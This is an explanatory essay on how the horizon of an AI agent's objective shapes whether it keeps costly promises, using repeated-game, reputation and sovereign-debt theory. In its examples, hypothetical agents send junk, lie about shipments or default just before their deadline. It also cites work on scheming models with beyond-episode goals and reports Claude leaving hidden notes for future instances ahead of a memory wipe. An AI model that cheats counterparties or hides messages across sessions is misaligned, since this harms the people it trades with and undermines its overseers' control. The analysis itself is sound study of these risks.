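# How the time horizon of an AI agent's objective affects its reliability as an economic counterparty

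## What is the time horizon of an agent's objective?

An AI agent's objective horizon is how far into the future results still count toward its objective. A trading program that maximises its cash balance on Friday has a horizon of a few days, and one that maximises a firm's profits over the coming decade has a horizon of ten years. Economists study the same thing in people and firms and call it time preference, or patience. The horizon matters whenever one side of a deal performs before the other, because after that only future consequences can give the other side a reason to perform. Software can now act for both sides of such deals, since language models with tools and accounts can search, order, negotiate and pay on their owners' behalf.

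Suppose a buyer's agent pays $1,000 on Monday for a batch of circuit boards, which the seller's agent must deliver the following Monday. Buying the parts and shipping the boards will cost the seller $700. The promise to deliver has already brought in the payment, so delivery is now a $700 expense, and its benefits (a second order, a good rating, no lawsuit) come later. If the objective of the seller's agent extends over years, the agent will consider those later benefits when deciding whether to deliver. If the objective ends on the Friday before delivery is due, the agent will give no weight to them or to the buyer's complaint.

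Counterparty reliability is the probability that an agent performs an obligation when performing costs it something. Hazard and Singh's *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce* likewise considers only commitments that cost the party making them, because a riskless arrangement that benefits everyone requires no trust.

### Why the boards might not arrive

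A seller's agent may fail to deliver a buyer's boards because it lacks incentive, competence or honesty, and the buyer can't tell which from the missing delivery alone. An agent without the incentive could have delivered, but it did $700 better on its objective by not delivering. An incompetent agent may have ordered the wrong part or lost track of the order. A dishonest one may have sold boards it knew it could not get, or reported a shipment that never left. Only the incentive depends directly on the horizon. An incompetent agent can ship to the wrong address however long its horizon is, and a patient agent may lie to protect a reputation it will want in year five.

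A buyer can sometimes tell these causes apart because they respond to different changes. If the buyer withholds payment until the goods arrive, a seller's agent that lacked only an incentive will deliver, but one that cannot use the ordering system will still fail. To detect dishonesty, the buyer has to compare the agent's messages with its logs, and may find some even in a deal the agent fulfilled. In real cases the causes mix, as when an agent skips a delivery to save money and then has a reason to lie about it.

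Hazard and Singh make a more ambitious claim, that an agent's time preference is a direct measure of its trustworthiness. Their intuition is that a shop serving local residents will sell better goods than one serving tourists, because the residents come back. The proof needs several assumptions, the most important being that an agent fulfils a commitment only when doing so maximises its own utility. Under that assumption, trustworthiness depends almost entirely on patience.

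But the assumption rules out scrupulous agents. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether training could produce deceptive models, describes a model that values the honesty of its answer and gives no weight to the answer's consequences. An agent that valued keeping its word in the same way would deliver the boards even if its objective had no time horizon. So the horizon predicts reliability only to the extent that the agent's conduct depends on consequences.

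### Fading value and fixed ends

An objective can have a horizon because the agent values a reward less the later it arrives. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the value now of one unit received one period later. In Hazard and Singh's example, someone indifferent between $90 today and $100 tomorrow has a discount factor of 0.90 per day. If that factor is constant, $100 in two days is worth $81 now, and $100 in three days is worth about $73.

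Future payoffs also count for less because they may never arrive. The continuation probability is the chance that a relationship, or the agent itself, lasts another period. Suppose the seller's agent has a discount factor of 0.98 per week, and each week there is a 90% chance that the buyer will still be a customer the week after. A dollar of next week's business is worth 98 cents today if the buyer stays and nothing if the buyer leaves, so its expected value today is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 dollars. This product, 0.882, is the effective discount factor, δ. A dollar that depends on the relationship lasting *k* more weeks is worth δ to the power *k* dollars today.

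Machine-learning texts often use one number for both an agent's patience and the chance that the interaction continues. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for training agents by reward, interprets a discount factor γ as the assumption that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1−γ. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) similarly treats it as a survival probability. Separating the two is useful when the agent is a trading partner. A perfectly patient agent, with a factor of 1, still has a δ of 0.5 if half its customers leave every week. A longer contract would help in that case, but it would do little for an agent whose own factor is 0.5.

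The usual measure of an agent's effective horizon is 1/(1−δ), which is the value of receiving one dollar per period forever, starting now (1 + δ + δ² + …). The horizon is 20 periods at a δ of 0.95, 2 periods at 0.5, and about eight and a half weeks for the seller above. It is also the average length of an interaction that ends with probability 1−δ each period.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per period still values a dollar twenty periods away at 36 cents, and it values later dollars gradually less. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure of the horizon, the number of periods needed to include all but a chosen fraction of the total value. If that fraction is 5%, the horizon is 59 periods at a discount factor of 0.95 and 5 periods at 0.5.

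These figures mean little without the length of a time step. Murphy points out that a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of two seconds when each step is a tenth of a second. If each step is a year, the same factor gives a horizon of 20 years.

A more patient agent has a higher discount factor but a lower discount *rate*, so confusing the two reverses any conclusion about its patience. The rate is the extra return per period that an agent demands for waiting, so the factor equals 1/(1 + rate). A factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.3%, and a factor of 0.5 to a rate of 100%. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates, so the smaller numbers there belong to the more patient subjects.

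An objective can also have a horizon because it covers only one episode. An episode is the bounded stretch of activity over which developers train or score an agent, such as a game of chess, a conversation or a simulated year of shopkeeping. An episode-bounded objective counts everything up to a fixed end at full value and nothing after it. As Murphy notes, a designer who knows the episode's length in advance can set the discount factor to 1. A myopic agent, which optimises only the present step or a very short period, is the extreme case of either kind of horizon, with a discount factor of 0 or an episode one step long.

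An agent that discounts the future values a dollar less the later it arrives, though never at zero. An agent with an episode-bounded objective values a dollar in full until the episode ends and at nothing afterwards. This difference affects when each agent is likely to misbehave. Suppose that every week for 20 weeks a seller's agent can gain $40 by breaking a promise, and that each breach costs it $100 in lost business three weeks later.

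| Seller's objective | Present weight of the $100 loss | Weeks in which breaking the promise pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, δ = 0.95 | $86 in every week | none |
| Discounted, δ = 0.5 | $12.50 in every week | all, from week 1 |
| Episode-bounded, ends after week 20 | $100 up to week 17, then $0 | weeks 18, 19 and 20 |

With a constant discount factor δ, the agent faces the same trade-off every week, so an impatient agent misbehaves from the start, mostly where penalties are slow. With a fixed end, the best policy generally depends on the time step, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The agent's behavior in weeks 18 to 20 is an end-of-horizon breach, which means breaking an obligation because the penalty would fall after the agent's horizon. For a buyer who relies on track records, seventeen clean weeks are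 therefore decent evidence that a discounting seller will behave in week 18, but almost no evidence about whether an episode-bounded seller will.

### Where a deployed agent's horizon comes from

Nobody types a discount factor into a deployed language-model agent. Its horizon has to come from somewhere else, and there are several candidates.

Training is the obvious influence on the time horizon of an agent's objective. Carlsmith distinguishes the episode developers have in mind from the "incentivized episode", the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring consequences. Results that come after training ends cannot affect the model's weights, so if training runs from January 1 to July 1, this period is at most six months and may be much shorter.

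An agent's time horizon may also differ from what the developers intended. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, the agent should take the point. Agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method, did so. Some agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, although that algorithm was also set to ignore later episodes.

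The incentivized episode also doesn't determine what goal the model learns. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, which earns much the same reward in training. That would be a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about what happens after the episode ends. One reason he gives to expect such goals is that a goal like "solve this problem" has no time limit unless something adds one. But he also points out that training penalises a model whenever it gives up reward during the episode for results afterwards, which makes such goals less likely. Both reasons seem right, and they don't settle whether any particular model has a beyond-episode goal.

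During training, a model may learn to budget in tokens, clicks or simulated steps, none of which converts to a fixed number of days. The delivery due next Monday could be two steps away for an agent that pauses over the weekend, or many thousands for one that keeps working.

The wording of an agent's instructions can also set its horizon. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) borrows the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform "in a few months". That instruction sets a deadline but doesn't cover anything after it, including warranties on the goods the agent has sold.

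Models do not always follow a stated date, however. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Where the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B, the small open model at the centre of the study, still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended largely on the position in which the option appeared, so it reflects a failure of competence rather than patience. Only commercial frontier models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, respected the deadline 95–100% of the time.

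The time horizon also depends on the scoring date, the day the agent's result is measured. An agent whose owner ranks it on each Friday's cash balance has a reason to treat Friday as the end, even if its instructions mention the long run. The owner can reduce this incentive by adding a terminal value to the final score, which accounts for assets, debts and reputation that outlast the episode. Without a terminal value, payment for an undelivered order counts as profit because the score leaves out the obligation to deliver it.

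The horizon might end with the session, when many agents lose their working memory, but the objective can outlast that memory. Hadfield and Koh recount that during safety testing Anthropic's model Claude, expecting a memory wipe, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. The same question arises over a longer period when a newer model replaces the agent. If the objective concerns the firm's account, the horizon continues because the successor inherits the account. Replacement does end an objective that concerns the model's own score, and the chance of replacement then lowers the continuation probability in every earlier period.

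Different people set these dates for different purposes, so the dates need not match. Suppose the developers of the seller's agent trained it on tasks lasting under an hour. Its owner has asked for the highest profit this quarter and ranks it every Friday. The session closes tonight, and the vendor will retire the model in the spring. Next Monday's delivery is beyond the horizon if the training episode, the Friday ranking or the session sets it, but well within the horizon if the written instruction or the retirement date does. Which of these governs the agent's behaviour is an empirical question that reading the prompt cannot settle. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI's objective to writing an incomplete contract, and add that we cannot be sure what an AI system is optimising, even if it was built to optimise.

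An agent's owner also has a time horizon, which may be longer or shorter than the agent's. A firm that has sold circuit boards for thirty years may run an agent whose objective ends every Friday, and a buyer who relies on the firm's name is then relying on the firm's horizon rather than the agent's. Hazard and Singh observe that a nearly bankrupt business may sell goods without proper quality checks. If such a firm deploys an agent with a long-term objective, the agent's horizon is longer than the owner's, at least until the owner rewrites the instructions. Hazard and Singh also note that a discount factor can reflect outside pressures, such as a firm's cost of capital, as well as temperament. An owner's money troubles can therefore shorten the horizon of a deal even when the software stays the same.

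### Task length is a separate measure

In AI, "time horizon" usually describes a model's capability rather than its objective. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. To estimate this task-length horizon, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

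People misread the measure often enough that METR (2026) published a note on its limits, which explains that it is not how long an AI can work independently. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

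According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November 2026 update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

As task-length horizons grow, agents become less likely to lose track of the buyer's order for circuit boards, but they don't necessarily have more incentive to deliver it. A model able to run a year-long construction project may have an objective that counts only today's score, and it will then use all of its planning ability to raise that score. Conversely, a weak model with the goal of growing a pension fund over forty years has a very long objective horizon but may still botch a ten-minute transfer.

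## Why does a short horizon tempt an agent to break a deal?

In a simple example, a buyer pays a seller's agent 30 in advance each week for the same part, which is worth 60 to the buyer. Supplying the part costs the agent 20, and sending junk costs nothing. The agent therefore earns 10 a week by delivering, or 30 once by sending junk, after which the buyer leaves for good. No court or platform steps in, so later orders are the agent's only incentive to deliver.

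### How patient must an honest seller be?

For an agent with an effective discount factor of δ, earning 10 a week from now on is worth 10/(1−δ) today. Honesty is worthwhile if that is at least 30, which requires a δ of at least 2/3. At a δ of 0.5, the honest stream is worth only 20, so the agent gains more by taking the 30 and losing the customer. In general, the threshold is 1 − h/c, where h is the weekly profit from honest delivery and c is the amount gained by cheating once. Cheating here brings in three weeks' honest profit, so the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1−δ), must be at least three weeks for honesty to be worthwhile.

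An agent's impatience and the risk of losing the buyer have the same effect on this sum. Suppose the agent's own discount factor is 0.95 and the buyer stays from one week to the next with a probability of 90%. Then δ is 0.855, honest trade is worth about 69, and the agent delivers. If the probability of staying falls to 60%, δ drops to 0.57, honest trade is worth about 23, and the agent cheats even though its own discount factor hasn't changed.

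The more an agent can gain by cheating, the higher its δ must be for it to stay honest. If junk brought in 100 instead of 30, with honest profit still at 10, the threshold would be 0.9, and the agent with a δ of 0.855 would break the deal. A clean record on small orders is therefore weak evidence that an agent will honor a large one. A borrower deciding whether to repay and a cartel member deciding whether to undercut its partners make the same comparison with different numbers.

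Word of mouth lowers the discount factor a seller needs to stay honest. Hazard and Singh describe a seller who makes $1 on a good item and $4 on a bad one. If cheating loses the seller only one regular customer, it needs a discount factor of 3/4 to stay honest. If the cheated buyer warns three regular customers, who each buy one item per period, 1/2 is enough. But the warning stops helping when the seller can cheat all of its customers in the same week, because its gains then grow in proportion to its losses. Software that handles every order at once is well placed to do that.

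### Slow or patchy detection

Suppose the buyer takes longer to notice the junk and leaves L weeks after the first bad delivery, where L was 1 until now. An agent that cheats can collect 30 in each of those L weeks, so delivering honestly is worth at least as much as cheating only if δ^L is at least 2/3. The agent with a δ of 0.855 still delivers at a lag of two weeks (δ^L = 0.731) but not at three (0.625). At a lag of twelve weeks, only an agent with a δ above 0.966 would deliver.

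In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) use the same exponent in a much more general setting. In their simplest case, news of a player's action can take up to K periods to arrive. They divide the game into K + 1 interleaved threads, and players respond to news only in the thread it came from. If news takes up to six days, for example, players respond to Monday's conduct on later Mondays. Each thread then works like the original game without a lag, but with a discount factor of δ^(K+1). Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain whatever they could have sustained with instant news. For an agent of fixed patience, however, slow detection has the same effect on incentives as impatience.

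The buyer may also miss some of the junk. If the buyer catches each bad delivery with probability p, the agent needs a δ of at least 2/(2+p) to keep the deal. That is 0.8 when the buyer catches half of them and 0.95 when the buyer catches one in ten. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a general bound on the strength of players' incentives that depends jointly on discounting and the precision of monitoring. A buyer can therefore compensate for an agent's impatience by inspecting more goods or inspecting them sooner.

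### A known last week

Suppose that trade will end after week 20 and that both sides know it. In week 20 the agent has no later orders to lose, so it will send junk. A buyer who foresees this will not pay in week 20. The agent's behavior in week 19 then cannot affect whether it gets an order in week 20, so it will send junk in week 19 too, and the buyer will not pay then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so the two never trade, although each honest delivery would have created a surplus of 40 for them to share.

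Game theorists call this backward induction. It applies to perfectly patient agents as well as impatient ones, because it depends on the end date and not on δ. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that with a fixed finite number of rounds the only equilibrium has both players defecting every time. They add an exception for games that have several equilibria when played once. In those games, players can threaten to end on a bad equilibrium instead of a good one, so they still have something to lose near the end.

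People do not behave this way. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, called the uniqueness of that outcome "disturbing", because in a very large number of experiments both players commonly cooperated for at least some time and ended up better off. Theorists still disagree about why. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, attribute the discrepancy to the number system, because people see no difference between a billion dollar bills and a billion and one, so a long game doesn't feel as if it has a definite last round. That explanation seems less promising for software that can read its deadline from a clock.

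An agent can also end up defecting without reasoning backwards. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated evolutionary dynamics in the finite game. Defectors eventually eliminated cooperation by exploiting it, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. Evolution may be a closer analogy than backward reasoning for agents that developers shape by trial and error, and it suggests that an agent's honesty late in an episode could depend on how long it was trained.

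If only the agent knows about the deadline, the damage is much smaller. An agent that doesn't discount will deliver for 19 weeks, send junk in week 20 and finish with 220. Cheating a week earlier would earn it 10 less. If the buyer takes L weeks to react, the agent does best by cheating in exactly the last L weeks. With a lag of four weeks, it starts cheating in week 17 and finishes with 280, compared with 270 if it starts in week 16 and 260 if it starts in week 18.

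The buyer is better off not knowing about the deadline, at least while the terms of the deal stay fixed. With instant detection, a buyer who doesn't know gets 19 good deliveries and one bad one, while a buyer who knows refuses the deal and gets none. The value of telling buyers about an agent's scoring date therefore depends on whether they can change the terms, for instance by paying on delivery, instead of refusing the deal.

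*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies two partners who each know their own exit date but not the other's. The partnership ends at the earlier date. In each period, each partner chooses whether to work, which lowers their own payoff but raises the other's by more. Neither discounts the future. If the dates are independent, the partners can cooperate up to the final period. A partner who knows the end is two periods away still works today, because the other probably expects to continue and will keep working only if the cooperation looks intact.

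Correlated deadlines make cooperation harder. In Salmi's model, the two partners' deadlines coincide with probability α. The simple strategy of working until the other partner shirks can be an equilibrium only if α is below (R−P)/(R+P), which is one half when R is three times P. Above that threshold, the partners can still cooperate for a long time, but only by choosing at random between working and shirking as their deadlines approach. Two agents whose owners both close their books on the last day of the quarter would be close to the correlated case.

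Neyman's *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* (1999) shows that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible, even if the players almost certainly know that number. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires that both sides know the end date, that each knows the other knows it, and so on without end. Full unravelling therefore looks like an extreme case for real markets. Cheating in the final L weeks, however, requires only that an agent know its own deadline.

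### Can one number measure trust?

Hazard and Singh define one agent as more trustworthy than another if, all else equal, it would give up more to fulfil a commitment. They prove that any single-number measure of trustworthiness that fits this definition is equivalent to the discount factor, and so claim that patience measures trustworthiness.

Besides self-interest, the proof relies on three assumptions. First, utilities add up, so two events together are worth the sum of their separate values. Second, gains and losses are comparable across agents, since otherwise nobody could say which of two agents had lost more. Third, preferences are stable, meaning that an agent that is indifferent between two sets of gains and losses today would also be indifferent if both were delayed by the same amount.

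Because utility is additive, Hazard and Singh can write an agent's total utility as a sum with one term per event. Stability requires that an agent indifferent between two options remain indifferent when everything moves s periods later, which is guaranteed only if the delay multiplies all the terms by the same constant. Each event's value must therefore carry a factor of x^t, where t is its date. Two agents can then differ only in x, and an agent with a higher x is willing to give up more now for the same later reward. So x is both the measure of trustworthiness and, by definition, the discount factor.

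A fixed deadline breaks the assumption that an agent's discount factor is stable. Suppose an agent doesn't discount future payoffs, but its objective ends after week 20. It can accept a commitment that costs 20 now and brings in 20 three weeks later. In week 10, the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, because it counts both amounts in full. In week 18, accepting means a loss of 20, because the repayment falls in week 21, which the agent doesn't count. No single discount factor can describe both choices. Hazard and Singh list an agent's decision to leave a market on a set date among the things that can change its discount factor. They allow such changes as long as they are slow compared with the pace of trade, but a deadline makes the change all at once.

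This matters for anyone who uses the paper's method to score sellers. In its example, a buyer who receives a good item learns that the seller's discount factor is at least 1/2, and further observations narrow the range. An episode-bounded seller would earn the same excellent score as one that sends good items on principle until its deadline approached.

The other assumptions are also doubtful for software agents. If an owner tells an agent to reach $1 million, the agent's objective isn't additive, because the dollar that reaches the target is worth far more than the next one. And if one agent's objective is cash while another's is customer ratings, someone has to invent an exchange rate to compare their losses. The theorem is best read as a statement about self-interested traders in a steady market.

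A patient agent may still cheat. Hazard and Singh concede that an agent with a high discount factor could steal if it thought the chance of getting caught, or the punishment, was small enough. The buyer's behavior also matters. If a buyer's agent keeps no memory of past orders and would buy again after receiving junk, even the most patient seller would do best to send junk every time.

The general result behind this is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a strong form of it, which says that if players in an infinitely repeated game are patient enough, any outcome that gives each player more than the worst the others can force on them can arise in equilibrium. The equilibrium relies only on threats the players would actually carry out. The result always holds for two players, and it holds for more under a technical condition. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection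 is the only equilibrium when the discount factor is below 1/2. At 1/2, cooperation becomes possible, along with many other patterns.

However, mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. If the buyer expects junk and never pays, and the agent expects never to see a second order, neither can gain by changing course alone, even at a δ of 0.99. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) lists this among the well-known complaints about such models, which typically cannot rule out any pattern of behaviour. It adds that their predictions require common knowledge of the exact discount factor, which a buyer dealing with a language-model agent is unlikely to have. So a high δ only removes one reason to cheat, though a very low δ is good evidence that an agent will cheat when nothing else restrains it.

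### Reputation before a deadline

The unravelling argument assumed that the buyer was certain the agent was calculating. Suppose instead that 20 buyers deal with the agent, one per week, and that each can see whether earlier buyers received junk. Everyone knows that trade ends after week 20, but the buyers think there is a 5% chance that the agent always keeps its promises, regardless of the consequences.

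In week 20 a calculating agent will send junk. The buyer gains 30 from a good part and loses 30 on junk, so the week 20 buyer pays only if the chance that the agent is a rule-keeper is at least 1/2. This gives a calculating agent in week 19 a reason to look like a rule-keeper. In equilibrium it delivers a good part just often enough that a good delivery raises the next buyer's estimate to 1/2. This doubles the chance of a good part in week 19, so that week's buyer needs an estimate of only 1/4. The required estimate halves again with each earlier week, to 1/8 in week 18, 1/16 in week 17 and 1/32 in week 16. The buyers' starting estimate of 5% is more than 1/32, so they pay, and even a calculating agent always delivers good parts through week 15.

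Only the last five weeks are at risk, even if trade lasts 200 weeks. If the initial estimate were 1%, the last seven weeks would be at risk.

Kreps and colleagues proved the original result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One player believes there is a small probability q that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. In every equilibrium of the kind they consider, the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If a calculating player defects first, it reveals that it is not restricted to tit-for-tat, and both sides defect from then on. While enough rounds remain, the calculating player does better by imitating tit-for-tat.

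The limits that Kreps and colleagues derive are loose. Suppose each player gets 1 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 1.5 and the victim gets −1. With q at 5%, their formula guarantees imitation only while more than 142 rounds remain. They point out that the limits greatly overstate the number of rounds with defection in at least one case. When the opponent is certain to play tit-for-tat, defection should appear only in the last round, but the formula allows for ten.

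The kind of doubt matters as much as its size. Kreps and colleagues also tried a version in which a player may simply enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one player's tastes are in doubt, both players defect throughout. If both players' tastes are in doubt, cooperation until the last few rounds is one of several possible equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that practically any outcome of the infinite game can be supported in a long finite one, however small the doubt, if the players suspect each other of being the right strange type. Reputation therefore protects trade when the suspected type plays tit-for-tat, but might wreck it when players suspect some other quirk.

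Andreoni and Miller tested the idea on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely subjects thought it was that their opponent was irrational or altruistic. The subjects' responses strongly supported the reputation theory. Salmi, summarising later experiments, reports that cooperation typically collapses towards the end of the game and that the collapse starts earlier among people who have played such a game before. AI agents may also stop cooperating earlier as they gain experience.

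In a market of AI agents, this makes agents that keep promises as a rule valuable beyond their own deals. As long as buyers believe that some of these agents exist but can't tell which they are, calculating agents have a reason to copy them. If buyers can tell from an agent's code, instructions or logs that it is calculating, this protection disappears, and the unravelling that uncertainty had prevented could return.

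### Paying for honesty

In the weekly example, the agent had a reason to deliver honestly because it earned 10 by doing so. Competition tends to remove such profits. If rival sellers pushed the price down to the cost of 20, the agent would earn nothing by staying honest and 20 by sending junk once. No discount factor below 1 would then keep it honest.

Klein and Leffler concluded in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that buyers who can't check quality in advance must pay more than the competitive price. The extra, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money", gives the seller a stream of profit that it would lose by cheating. In the weekly example, the lowest price that keeps an agent honest is the cost of proper delivery divided by δ.

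| Agent's δ | Lowest price that keeps it honest | Would a buyer who values the part at 60 pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21.05 | yes |
| 0.855 | 23.39 | yes |
| 0.57 | 35.09 | yes |
| 1/3 | 60 | only just |
| 0.1 | 200 | no |

The agent with a δ of 0.57, which cheated at a price of 30, would deliver at 36. Short horizons therefore make trade more expensive before they make it impossible. They also give buyers a reason to distrust low prices. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers refuse to pay less than the quality-assuring price because they know that a seller who accepts less will send poor-quality goods. Where the necessary premium exceeds what quality is worth to them, they settle for goods whose quality they can check before buying.

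A price above cost attracts new sellers, who can't compete by cutting the price. Klein and Leffler argue that these sellers instead compete by spending money on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. These investments work as collateral, and so does conspicuous advertising, because it shows buyers how much the seller stands to lose.

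Several of Klein and Leffler's assumptions fit software agents poorly. They assume that a firm caught cheating can't return to the industry under a new name, but an operator may be able to register a new account in minutes. Hazard and Singh suggest that buyers respond by starting with a pessimistic estimate of every newcomer, but this makes good newcomers wait longer for recognition. Klein and Leffler also assume a limit on how much a cheater can increase its output. At a real interest rate of 5%, a high enough price will keep a seller honest as long as cheating wouldn't let it increase its output by more than 20 times. That is a safe assumption for a hamburger stand, but an agent that can accept any number of prepaid orders overnight, without intending to fill them, might exceed the limit.

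Klein and Leffler note that no price premium can keep a seller honest if both sides know which period is the last. The seller will cheat in that period however much it earns, and cooperation then unravels backwards through the earlier periods. If buyers know only that the seller will stop some day, a premium can still work, though some of them will happen to buy in the seller's last period and be cheated. Paying more therefore helps with an agent that discounts the future, but much less if the agent's deadline is public.

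Buyer and seller can also split the payment, with part of it in advance and the rest as a bonus that the buyer promises to pay after a good delivery. If no court will enforce the bonus, the buyer is also tempted to break the deal. Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract when both sides keep to it because of the value of continuing the relationship. In Jonathan Levin's 2003 model of relational contracts, the amounts at stake in such promises cannot exceed the discounted value of the surplus that the relationship will create in future. Rearranging the payments moves the temptation from one side to the other but does not raise this limit. In the weekly example the surplus is 40 a week. If both sides share the same δ, delivery at a cost of 20 is sustainable only if 40δ/(1−δ) is at least 20, so δ must be at least 1/3. This is also the point in the table at which the buyer stops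 being willing to pay.

Few real deals depend on future business alone. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, observes that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement. If a court or platform promptly took back 15 of the 30 that the agent gained by cheating, the threshold for δ would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Outside enforcement is especially useful when customers come and go, because it can penalize a seller whose buyer would have left anyway. But the penalty, or the loss of a bond posted in advance, has to come within the agent's horizon. Otherwise the agent can breach at the end of its horizon and leave its owner to pay.

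## How much credit can an agent with a short horizon be given?

A loan is the hardest deal to offer an agent with a short horizon, because the lender hands over all the money before the borrower repays any of it. A buyer of circuit boards can avoid going first by paying on delivery, but a lender can't, because borrowers take out loans to get money early.

Suppose an agent owes D today, and that if it defaults nobody will ever lend to it again. From the next period on, access to credit is worth v per period to the agent, perhaps because it can accept orders it couldn't otherwise finance. The agent has also pledged collateral worth C, which the lender keeps after a default. Defaulting saves the agent D. It costs C now and v in every later period, and those later losses are worth δv + δ²v + …, or δv/(1−δ), today. So the agent repays if

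D ≤ δv/(1−δ) + C.

This is the same condition as for repeated trade, except that the debt replaces the gain from sending junk. If v is 5 and there is no collateral, the agent will repay a debt of up to 95 when δ is 0.95, up to 20 when it is 0.8 and up to 5 when it is 0.5. D includes interest, so at an interest rate of 5% the agent with a δ of 0.95 can borrow about 90.

Lenders who know the limit will not lend beyond it. Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, conclude that when there is no penalty for default, the result is no lending rather than many defaults. If lenders are well informed, an agent's short horizon will therefore lead mostly to refused applications, and a low default rate is poor evidence that borrowers are patient.

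A publicly known end date lowers the limit to C. If the agent's objective ends after period 20, it has no future borrowing to protect in that period, so it will repay no more than its collateral is worth. Lenders foresee this and, by the same backward induction that ended the weekly trade in parts, make no unsecured loans in earlier periods either. If only the agent knows the date, it can repay punctually for months and then default on one last loan. An agent whose owner ranks it on Friday's cash balance gains from a loan due on Monday, because the repayment comes after the ranking.

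### Debt without courts

Economists developed this theory for governments, which courts can rarely force to pay. In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) report that 77% of the dollar loans to Latin America held by Americans were in default by the end of 1935. They argue that governments repay mainly to avoid being shut out of future borrowing. A country that borrows after a bad harvest repays after a good one because it expects to need another loan when the harvest fails again. Lenders can therefore cap credit at the point where the borrower's gain from defaulting equals its loss.

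In this account v depends on how much the borrower will need credit later. It rises with the variability of the country's income, since a country with steady income has little use for loans. A government that plans to borrow for some years and then never again will default as soon as it has to make net repayments, so rational lenders never lend to it. Eaton and Gersovitz add that fast-growing countries may be poor risks for the same reason. Similarly, a new trading agent that needs one loan to buy its first stock, and expects to fund itself from profits afterwards, may have no reason to repay even if it is perfectly patient.

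The ceiling also applies to the agent's total debt, which a single lender may not be able to see. If ten lenders each lend 20 to an agent with a δ of 0.8, believing the loan is safe, they will have lent 200 to a borrower that will repay 20. An AI agent could apply to all ten in a minute, whereas a government needs months to arrange that many loans.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that exclusion cannot support any lending. Suppose a trading agent borrows 80 each month at 1% interest, buys stock, sells it for 85.80, repays 80.80 and keeps 5. Under the formula, an agent with a δ of 0.95 will repay, because 80.80 is below 95. But if the agent defaults once and keeps the 85.80, it can spend 80 on next month's stock, keep the other 5.80, and do the same every month after that. It then makes 5.80 a month instead of 5 and never needs a lender again. The formula fails here because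 it sets v to 5, but v is zero for an agent that can keep its own money.

Bulow and Rogoff prove this for a country with uncertain income and any pattern of loans and repayments. The country's debt can't be worth more than its entire future income, so there is a smallest fraction, k, of that income's value that the debt never exceeds. When the debt is near this ceiling, the country stops repaying and starts a fund with foreign investors. In the first year it pays in less than the repayment it has skipped. In each later year it pays in the scheduled repayment less a fraction k of its income, or draws out money if the old contract would have given it a new loan. The fund's value always equals k times the value of future income, minus the old debt. By the definition of k, this is never negative, so the investors never have to trust the country. The country has the same protection against bad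 years as before and more left to spend. It will therefore default unless k is zero, which would mean that nobody was lending to it.

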